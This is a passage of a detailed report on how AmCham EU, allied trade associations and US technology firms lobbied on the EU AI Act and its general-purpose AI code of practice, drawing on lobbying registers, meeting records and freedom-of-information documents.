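# How AmCham EU and US technology companies lobbied on the EU AI Act

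## AmCham EU, its allies and the law they sought to change

The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) is a business association in Brussels that lobbies the EU institutions on behalf of US companies operating in Europe. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to any company that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and many of the largest are American. From the first draft in 2021 to the amendments of June 2026, AmCham EU, several other trade associations and the companies themselves tried to shape the law's requirements.

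Lobbying of this kind is legal and common in Brussels. The EU's Transparency Register, the public database in which organisations declare their lobbying, held 17,269 entries in May 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47 per cent of them and NGOs 27 per cent, according to the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU (2026).

### An American chamber in Brussels

AmCham EU began in 1962 as the Common Market Panel, which a handful of companies formed within the American chamber in Belgium. AmCham EU says they hoped to open a dialogue with the young European institutions. The panel became a full committee in 1978 and set up standing committees on separate policies in 1981. It took its present name and became an independent organisation in 2003/2004, according to AmCham EU's *About us*. It was already known for its lobbying in the 1990s. DeSmog, a news site that investigates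 climate lobbying, cites a 1996 article in which the political scientist Maria Green Cowles credited the group with bringing American-style lobbying to the EU. In 1998 The Economist reported that it was commonly seen as "the most effective lobbying force in town".

The association ended 2025 with a record 169 member companies, according to AmCham EU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2022 its members included companies outside technology, such as ExxonMobil, Dow, Philip Morris and Lockheed Martin, but technology companies are prominent in the parts of the association that matter for AI. Marco Moragón of Workday, a business software company, chaired the Digital Economy Committee in November 2026, according to AmCham EU's *Sparking a digital policy dialogue*. Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM previously held the post. Leclerc moderated a panel with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered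 the AI Act through the European Parliament, and a director from the European standards bodies, according to AmCham EU's *Tidying up tech policy*. AmCham EU's *Leadership update* lists the results of one round of internal elections, in which a Meta employee won a seat on the association's Policy Group and an AT&T employee became vice-chair of the digital committee.

AmCham EU's member companies work out positions in its committees. The chairs and vice-chairs of all the committees sit together in the Policy Group, which approves each committee's annual programme and any advocacy it proposes, settles conflicts between committees, and ensures that the association has a single clear message, according to AmCham EU's *Policy Group*. A published AmCham EU paper therefore shows what the membership could agree on, but usually not which company wanted a given sentence or which ones accepted it reluctantly.

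According to DeSmog's account of the register data, AmCham EU declared lobbying costs of between €1.25 million and €1.5 million for 2021, and more than €5.5 million over the previous five years. Some of its members spend much more, with Google alone declaring €5.75 million in 2021. The companies also have far more direct contact with lawmakers. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) reports 458 published meetings between members of Parliament and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft from January 2025 on, compared with 101 for AmCham EU. The association offers a collective voice and high-level access. In 2025, senior executives from its member companies met the presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the European Council.

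Two other bodies have names that are easily confused with AmCham EU's. The US Chamber of Commerce in Washington is a separate organisation that publishes its own positions, such as its transatlantic technology priorities (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021), though it also issues an annual economic report jointly with AmCham EU. The line under the headline of Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario's article, for example, attributes AmCham EU's meetings to the US Chamber. AmCham Ireland lobbies the Irish government and files its own returns under Irish law. Lobbying.ie's *American Chamber of Commerce Ireland* includes a return for a submission to a European consultation.

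The AmChams have ties to each other, however. The US Chamber accredits the American chambers across Europe, 49 of which belong to a common network, and in 2025 AmCham EU launched a partnership scheme to coordinate advocacy with national chambers. When two AmChams make the same demand, they may therefore be acting together.

### The allied associations

Five technology associations appear repeatedly alongside AmCham EU in the lobbying on the Act. The budgets below are those the associations declared in 2021, as collected in *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021). The study is by Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, two groups critical of corporate lobbying.

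- DigitalEurope, the largest at €1.25 million, counts Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its members, but also Huawei, Airbus and Bayer.
- DOT Europe (€500,000) represents online platforms, Google and Meta among them.
- BSA – The Software Alliance (€500,000) has its headquarters in the US and speaks mainly for makers of business software, such as Microsoft and IBM.
- CCIA Europe (€400,000) is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US body whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.
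- ITI, the Information Technology Industry Council (€200,000), also has its headquarters in the US and brings together hardware, software and internet companies, again including the largest.

A big company can make its case under its own name and through half a dozen associations. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, a chart of the organisations around 20 leading companies, shows AmCham EU in the same network as Allied for Startups, which Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple help to fund. Raphaël Kergueno of Transparency International told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that a company that is "smart in Brussels" also has its associations and think tanks push its position. If an official receives six similar letters, they may reflect broad agreement across an industry or the views of a few companies that belong to several associations.

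### What the AI Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers according to the risk their use creates. It bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or works as a safety component in a medical device. These systems may go on sale only if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The third tier requires transparency, so chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems, such as spam filters and most video games, face no new obligations.

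Most of the lobbying concerned which systems count as high-risk and who is responsible for meeting the requirements for them. The Act puts most of the duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and places it on the market. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, for example, the software company must document and test the tool before selling it, in many cases without an outside inspector. The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool and monitor its performance. Moving any duties from provider to deployer therefore shifts cost and legal exposure from the software company to its customers.

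General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because one model can have thousands of uses and its developer may not know most of them. The Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for these models, but the final Act does. Every provider must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the maximum fine is 7 per cent or €35 million.

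### How the proposal became law

Three institutions make an EU law of this type, and each gives lobbyists a different opening.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. It consulted the public on AI regulation in 2020 and published its draft in April 2021. Lobbyists can reply to consultations and meet the commissioners, their advisers and the civil servants who write the draft. Lobbying at this stage is especially useful because everyone afterwards works from the Commission's text.

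The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, weeks after AmCham EU published a paper on the draft. National officials negotiate the text there line by line, and the presidency, which rotates between countries every six months, circulates compromise texts. A company can approach the presidency, the 27 national delegations in Brussels, or ministries in national capitals, which may listen to it if it has a factory or data centre in their country.

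Two committees shared the work in Parliament, each with a lead member called the *rapporteur*. Members tabled more than 3,000 amendments before Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. Lobbyists commonly send members ready-made amendments that show the new wording beside the old. A busy office can table these with little change.

Representatives of the three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed meetings known as the trilogue. Outsiders cannot attend and have no official right to see the drafts, so influence at this stage depends on leaks and on negotiators willing to talk. Governments also circulate unofficial statements of their position, called non-papers, and a company that has persuaded a government can get its views heard that way. The trilogue ended in a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament and Council formally adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it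 entered into force on 1 August.

The Act still left many details to Commission guidelines, a code of practice for general-purpose models and harmonised standards. Technical committees that include company engineers write those standards. The law itself could also change, as it did in June 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### What the industry spends

Journalists most often cite technology lobbying figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which add up what companies and associations declare in the Transparency Register. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives totals of €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. These totals cover lobbying of the EU on all subjects, and no one has to declare what they spent on the AI Act alone.

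| Year | Whom the count covers | Declared annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 digital companies and associations (spending data for only some) | €97 million |
| 2023 | 565 registered digital actors | €113 million |
| 2025 | 733 registered digital actors | €151 million |
| 2026 | Technology registrants declaring €1 million or more | €73 million |

The last row is a narrower count, so it does not show that spending halved. It comes from LobbyControl's (2026) ranking of the biggest lobbies in every sector, which covers 173 companies and associations and puts their total spending at €381.75 million. Technology spent more than any other sector, ahead of banking at €66.7 million (Pisonero Hernández, 2026).

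*The Lobby Network*, which supplied the first figure, started from 1,277 companies in the register with an interest in digital policy, kept those whose business is digital technology, and added the members of the main associations. Companies declare their costs in ranges, and the study took the bottom of each range except the lowest, so its total is conservative. It left out the spending of 69 companies that work mainly in other sectors, and had no figures for about a hundred more. AmCham EU does not appear in the study's ranking of digital associations, although its budget would have put it level with DigitalEurope. The sector total seems to leave it out too, presumably because it represents companies of every kind.

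It is harder to say how much of the later growth is new money. The number of registered actors rose by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2025, partly because AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI arrived and partly because of new transparency rules, according to Bursa's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. Average spending per actor barely changed, from €200,000 to about €206,000, so some of the rise in the total comes from the larger number of registered actors. The ten largest spenders did increase their spending, from €40 million to €49 million, and Amazon alone added over €4 million. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each, according to Kroet's (2025) *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. But the top ten's share of the total has stayed at about a third since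 2021.

These figures are self-declared, and officials rarely check them. In *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found at least 12 implausibly high entries among the 175 registrants declaring €1 million or more, and they suspect other companies of declaring too little. The figures are a fair guide to scale and direction, but not much more.

### How researchers trace lobbying

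Besides budgets, the register shows who lobbies and on which files, but not what they asked for. Bank and colleagues add that entries can be a year or two old and that the register often omits lobbying directed at national governments on EU laws, a serious gap for the AI Act, which the Council had to approve.

Published meeting records show only part of the lobbying. During the drafting of the Act, the Commission disclosed the meetings of commissioners, their close advisers and directors-general, but not those of the lower-ranking officials who did most of the writing. It extended the requirement to other managers only in 2025. Until the rules changed in late 2023, Parliament required only committee chairs, rapporteurs and the *shadow rapporteurs* who follow a file for the other political groups to report meetings. Most members therefore did not have to report theirs while Parliament was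 amending the Act. National governments disclose even less. A published entry typically gives only a date, two names and a few words on the subject.

Freedom-of-information requests reveal more. EU law gives the public a right to request documents from the institutions, and campaigners and journalists have used it to obtain lobby letters, position papers and officials' notes of meetings. The institutions can refuse or black out passages, for instance to protect commercial interests or an unfinished decision, and their answers may arrive after the vote. Phone calls and conversations that nobody wrote down leave no documents to release. The results also depend on who asks, because a group that requests files on technology companies will learn little about others lobbying the same officials.

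The last of the four methods is to compare a lobby's demands with successive drafts and the final law. It is the only one that bears directly on results, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. The Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Commission's plans to reopen its digital laws in the Digital Omnibus were largely the result of technology lobbying, and that the Commission had adopted the companies' messages. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the industry to respond. Officials may share a company's message because they already held that view, or because they heard it from a national government or from European companies with their own interests.

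Lobbyists also choose whom to meet. In Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario's data, 35.6 per cent of US organisations' meetings with members of Parliament were with the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group. Its members hold many key committee seats, but Kergueno also saw an "alignment" between the party and the technology companies on deregulation. If so, some of those meetings were with members who already agreed with the companies. The evidence for influence is stronger where a demand is missing from one draft, a document shows that lobbyists put it to the negotiators, and the next draft contains it in nearly the same words.

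## The contest over general-purpose AI in the Act, 2021 to 2023

AmCham EU first responded to the AI Act in April 2021, welcoming the Commission's risk-based approach and asking for rules aimed at specific high-risk uses (*EU proposes first-ever legal framework on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). It published a position paper that July and then draft amendments. By the autumn of 2022 it disliked the direction of the text, because the French presidency of the Council had proposed duties for general-purpose AI that May and several members of Parliament had tabled similar ones.

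AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022), which came out on 27 November 2022, contains six demands:

1. A definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which was narrower than the Commission's.
2. No duties for AI tools that have no particular intended purpose.
3. A high-risk label only for systems that make or significantly influence decisions, where those decisions carry an actual risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
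4. Requirements flexible enough to fit many kinds of system and to leave room for harmonised standards.
5. A division of duties between providers and users (the Act's later "deployers") according to who is able to meet them, including by contract.
6. Self-assessment, with no compulsory outside inspection for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

On general-purpose tools and on self-assessment, AmCham EU was defending the Commission's original draft against amendments. On the other four points it wanted changes.

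### Whether a model's maker should have duties

The case for sparing general-purpose tools is that the Act bases duties on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no specific purpose until somebody builds it into a product. The same model can be put to a low-risk use like drafting marketing emails or a riskier one like ranking job applicants. AmCham EU therefore wanted the duties to fall on whoever decides the intended purpose. Duties on the model's maker would apply whether or not anyone used the model for something risky, and would raise costs "without addressing actual risks".

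Many of the high-risk requirements also make sense only for a known use. Training data must represent the people the system will affect, and the system must be accurate enough for its task. A model's maker cannot show that its data represent applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal if it does not know that a customer is hiring nurses there.

Critics replied that some faults are in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. If the training data contain prejudice, every product built on the model can reproduce it. The model's developer holds the data and can retrain the model. A small company that rents access over the internet can test the outputs for its own purpose, but it usually cannot see or repair the cause of a fault. In *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, called for due diligence along the whole chain of companies, "starting at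 the top". It also opposed letting developers escape responsibility by using a standard disclaimer to rule out high-risk uses.

Each side was right about different duties. The seller of a hiring tool is better placed than the maker of the underlying model to test whether the tool treats job applicants fairly, because that depends on how it works in hiring. Only the model's maker can fully document the training data or examine the model's dangerous capabilities before release. AmCham EU therefore had a good argument against applying all the high-risk requirements to every model, but its case for exempting models from all of them was weaker.

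### A CV-screening tool under three versions of the law

Suppose a small company rents a large language model from a bigger company, builds software on it that ranks job applicants, and sells that software to an employer.

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | AmCham EU's demand, 2022 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | No specific duties | No specific duties | Documentation for the authorities and for the software company, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content; more if the model poses systemic risk |
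| Software company (provider) | All high-risk requirements, self-assessed | High-risk requirements in a more flexible form, self-assessed | All high-risk requirements, some of them softened, self-assessed |
| Employer (deployer) | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep logs | The same, with a share of the responsibility for continued compliance | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep logs, inform workers and applicants |

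The ranking tool is high-risk in all three versions because it significantly influences who gets a job. In a 2022 white paper on the Act, OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or serves as a primary input for them, but wanted to exclude software that only helps people write job descriptions.

Suppose the hiring tool ranks applicants with foreign names lower. Under the Commission's proposal, the software company had to find and correct the fault, and the model's maker had no binding duty to help. AmCham EU's version would have kept this division of responsibility. Under the adopted Act, the model's maker must give the software company information about the model's capabilities, limits and training data, but it still does not have to test the model for bias in hiring.

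If the employer skips the specialist software and sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system itself and takes on a provider's duties.

### Lobbying the Council, 2022

Much of the evidence for 2022 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a February 2023 study that draws on interviews and freedom-of-information requests. At a Politico conference sponsored by Google in April 2022, Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, called for a clearer division of responsibility between providers, deployers and users. In July Google told the Commission in a paper that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that rules on matters such as data governance would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". That autumn Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act did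 not need a section on general-purpose AI, and that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose.

Trade associations joined in on 27 September, when BSA led ten of them in a joint statement urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals (BSA, 2022). The associations warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and of severe harm to open-source development in Europe.

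Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told the Observatory that Big Tech had approached some companies in his network to sign the statement. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies, which would have to do the compliance work if model makers did not. Allied for Startups, which Big Tech helps to fund, did sign. It said that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the proposed duties would also cover many European start-ups. An exclusion would benefit start-ups that develop their own general-purpose models but would probably hurt those that build on other companies' models.

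OpenAI sent its seven-page white paper to Commission and Council officials in the same month. Under the French draft, a provider could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, and proposed exempting providers that regularly check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it. It also opposed an amendment in Parliament that would have classified systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text for human writing, and asked that safety updates not trigger a new conformity assessment.

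The white paper became public only in June 2023, through the Time magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". That summary is fair to much of the paper, although OpenAI's point about misuse was a reasonable criticism of the draft.

The US government made the same case. In a non-paper sent to the Czech presidency in September 2022 and quoted by the Observatory, it warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". It also criticised the definition of AI and the unclear criteria for high-risk uses, both of which AmCham EU raised two months later. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, BSA and the US government had all made the argument about general-purpose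 AI before AmCham EU published its paper, so it is hard to attribute any effect on the Council to AmCham EU in particular.

The Council adopted its position in December. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide which ones in a later act, and providers could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses. The Observatory attributed the delay to the lobbying. Its own documents suggest another cause as well, since minutes from May 2022 show that some governments opposed covering general-purpose AI as soon as France proposed it. The industry also did not get the exclusion it had asked for. In its *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022), Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, still objected to the inclusion of general-purpose AI.

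### ChatGPT and Parliament's position

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three days after AmCham EU published its paper. In March 2023 Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

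By mid-January 2023 members of the European Parliament had reported 1,012 meetings on AI, 56 per cent of them with companies and trade associations, according to the Observatory's February study. Google had the most, at 28. The European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a second study from late 2023, counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs reported between January and 12 October 2023. Two-thirds (185) were with business and about one in ten with civil society. In March, the busiest month, AmCham EU had seven of the 67 meetings, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry. The parliamentary figures are minimums because most MEPs did not have to report meetings.

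Parliament dropped the rapporteurs' idea before it voted in June. It wrote a separate article for *foundation models*, its term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Providers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The text no longer contained the clause that OpenAI had opposed. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

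The Observatory also concluded that the lobbying had worked. The timing fits, but a compromise was likely even without the March meetings, because Parliament had been split over how to regulate general-purpose AI since 2022. The Greens and the Left wanted to make every system with undetermined uses high-risk. The liberal Renew group would have applied only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the right-wing ECR group none at all. Even the European People's Party proposed a limited conformity assessment, in an amendment that AmCham EU specifically criticised.

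The companies were not satisfied. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the remark and said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

European companies also complained, and in June about 150 of them signed an open letter warning that the rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs and liability. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to Mistral AI. Mistral, a Paris start-up only weeks old, had just raised €105 million. In *EU AI Act* (2023), the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan asked for an OECD-style definition of AI, a narrower high-risk class and a new balance between developers and deployers. These requests were close to AmCham EU's own.

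GitHub (a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Creative Commons and the research group EleutherAI accepted that the Act should set duties for foundation models. They asked for those duties to be proportionate and to take account of open-source development.

Other groups pushed for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted a broad definition that would also cover systems able to act or to plan over long periods. European Digital Rights complained that Parliament's text covered foundation models only to a limited extent.

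### The trilogue

After Parliament voted, the companies turned to the governments and the Commission. In papers for member states, which the Observatory obtained from Sweden, Google argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's, but wanted to delete its references to independent experts. Both companies opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training material and wanted transparency duties that would have excluded chatbot text.

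Meta submitted a 134-page table that copied the negotiators' four-column layout, with the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council side by side. In the fourth column, where the negotiators' document would have had the draft agreement, Meta put "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. Few campaign groups have the staff to produce such a document.

A second US non-paper followed in August 2023, with suggested edits to the text. Under one of these edits, the experts who check foundation models would need to be only "sufficiently" independent.

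The negotiators were by then considering tiers, with extra duties for the most capable models. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft argued for rules on that category alone. The Observatory infers, probably rightly, that someone had told the company about the talks. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) opposed the plan, and in particular any threshold based on computing power, training data or numbers of users. It argued that two models can take the same amount of computation to train even if only one has had careful data checks and safety testing. It compared performance tests to crash tests for cars. Google wanted the Commission to work with industry and other experts to draw up a code of practice for the most advanced models, and wanted the law otherwise to cover general-purpose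 AI only in high-risk applications.

The most serious threat to the rules came in November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches, as Agence Europe reported. France had hopes for its start-up Mistral, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. The proposal suited the American companies, and Mistral had American connections: its founders had worked at Google and Meta, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was an investor. But France and Germany also had an obvious interest of their own in protecting young companies that were trying to catch up with the American ones.

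Parliament refused the three governments' plan. Voss, who had opposed the stricter proposal in March, wrote that "we cannot accept" it, according to Fortune (2023). The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* rejected the argument that regulators should look only at finished products, noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. On 27 November six associations, including BSA, CCIA and ITI, again criticised the plans for general-purpose AI in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), which AmCham EU did not sign.

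The political agreement of 8 December kept two tiers and binding duties for every general-purpose model, with the exemptions for open source. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the kind of threshold that Google had opposed. Providers of such models must test them against hostile use, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act also includes the code of practice that Google had suggested, but as a way to show compliance with binding rules.

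The companies had mixed results on the details. Microsoft's objection to independent experts succeeded, since the Act does not oblige providers to hire outside testers. But the Act kept the summary of training content and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) thought the deal too weak and argued that rules on cybersecurity and safety should have covered all models, as Parliament had wanted. The Observatory had written before the final session that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements that were needed. That was too pessimistic about the duties for the largest models, but closer to the truth for other models.

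AmCham EU's *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) called the agreement a "critical milestone" and said that key issues, which it did not name, remained for the technical meetings.

### How the six demands fared

The adopted Act met AmCham EU's request for a narrower definition of AI. The Commission's draft covered software built with any technique on a long list, which included some ordinary statistical methods. The adopted Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, which is close to the OECD's revised wording of November 2023. The Czech presidency had begun to narrow the definition before AmCham EU's paper appeared, and AmCham EU praised it for doing so.

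AmCham EU wanted no duties for general-purpose tools, but the Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its customers do with the model. The Act still reflects part of AmCham EU's reasoning, because it does not treat a model as high-risk in itself and places the high-risk requirements on whoever turns the model into a product for a high-risk use.

The Act largely met AmCham EU's demand for a narrower high-risk class. A system on the Act's list escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides this for itself. During the trilogue, more than a hundred civil society organisations called the idea a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's legal service also criticised it. The final wording is stricter than AmCham EU's. A listed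 system counts as high-risk unless an exception applies, and the provider must document and register its decision. A system that profiles people can never use the exception, so the CV-screening tool would stay in the class.

The Act partly met the demand for flexible requirements. The Commission had wanted training data to be "free of errors and complete", but the Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". All the main requirements remain, and harmonised standards supply the detail, as the Commission had planned from the start.

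The Act partly met AmCham EU's request that users (deployers) share duties with providers. Deployers have more duties than in the Commission's draft, but providers keep the main responsibility for design, testing and documentation, and cannot sign it away by contract. Some of the added duties were not what AmCham EU had in mind, such as Parliament's requirement that public bodies and certain private deployers assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights.

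The Act met AmCham EU's demand for self-assessment. Providers check their own compliance for every use the Act lists as high-risk, except some biometric systems, which an outside body must assess if the provider has not followed harmonised standards. The Commission had proposed the same arrangement in 2021, so AmCham EU only needed the amendments that would have extended outside assessment to all the listed uses to fail.

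## The code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act does not specify which systemic risks the makers of the most capable models must test for, or how, and it gives little detail on what a provider's copyright policy should contain. Lawmakers left these details to a code of practice because testing methods were changing quickly and technical standards take years to write. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the code helps companies comply until the standards are ready. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, the Commission could set common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, when providers' duties took effect.

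The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. A provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods work equally well. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) expect that to take much more effort. They also argue that some in the EU measured the code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

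### Who got to shape the drafts

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, with support from its AI Office, the unit that supervises general-purpose models. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and authors' organisations could comment. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

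Companies that make models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, found that 15 of the invitees, nearly half, were US companies. They included all five Big Tech companies, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and the Observatory's sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the meetings open to these organisations, participants sent in questions beforehand and voted on which ones the experts should answer. They could not unmute or post comments. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

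In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. Google was right about the numbers, since only about 30 of the nearly 400 approved organisations were invited as model providers. But the numbers mattered little, because most participants were muted in meetings and the developers could talk directly to the people writing the text.

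These workshops had a practical justification, because the experts needed to know which tests developers could run. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the Commission said that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage", which is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. In June 2025, Nemitz, who retired from a senior Commission post that year, and Oueslati wrote that a few US companies had also had exclusive access to the latest version of the text, but they cited no document for this.

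The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All five Big Tech companies are corporate members of CEPS. The Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest, as reported by Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

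The consultants prepared meetings and, according to the Observatory's sources, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That gave them some room to influence the text, but the Observatory gives no example of a summary that favoured a client. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem.

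### AmCham EU and the other lobbies

AmCham EU published little about the code. Its *Public consultation on Apply AI Strategy* (2025) criticises the Act but does not mention the code. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published a week before the final text, complains only that companies had just four weeks to comment on the Commission's separate guidelines for general-purpose models. AmCham EU did not sign the joint statements that other associations issued in April and May 2025. It may have raised the code in private, but the documented lobbying came from its members and other associations. AmCham Ireland answered the Commission's opening consultation with *AmCham response to EU consultation on trustworthy general purpose AI* (2024).

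The US Chamber of Commerce in Washington was much more outspoken. In an article for the Chamber, Heiber and Torres (2024) called the first draft "deeply flawed", said that it would force companies to disclose trade secrets, and urged US policymakers to raise the matter with the Europeans. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent a critical letter to the Commission and several European governments, according to MLex's *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Bloomberg reported that the letter called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. The Trump administration was already hostile to EU digital rules, so it may not have needed the Chamber's prompting.

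Google and Microsoft also lobbied national governments, whose representatives had to approve the code. Germany's lobby register contains some of their papers. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists a 102-page paper that Google sent to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) lists seven papers that Microsoft sent to German ministries between December 2024 and October 2025.

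In April 2025, 15 European industry associations, most of them national ones such as Bitkom, called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They were especially worried about legal uncertainty for companies that modify someone else's model. A month later, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, BSA, ITI and six other associations signed *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), which objected to compulsory third-party involvement in risk assessments and to some of the copyright measures.

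### Large-scale illegal discrimination

The code's first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted both "large-scale" and "illegal" removed. CDT (2024) argued that providers might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities.

The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks, which they were only to consider. Discrimination was still in the compulsory group. Google and Microsoft then asked member states, in identical wording, to have it moved to the optional group, according to papers that the Observatory obtained. The third draft made the change and left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, as listed in Tech Policy Press' *Human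 Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

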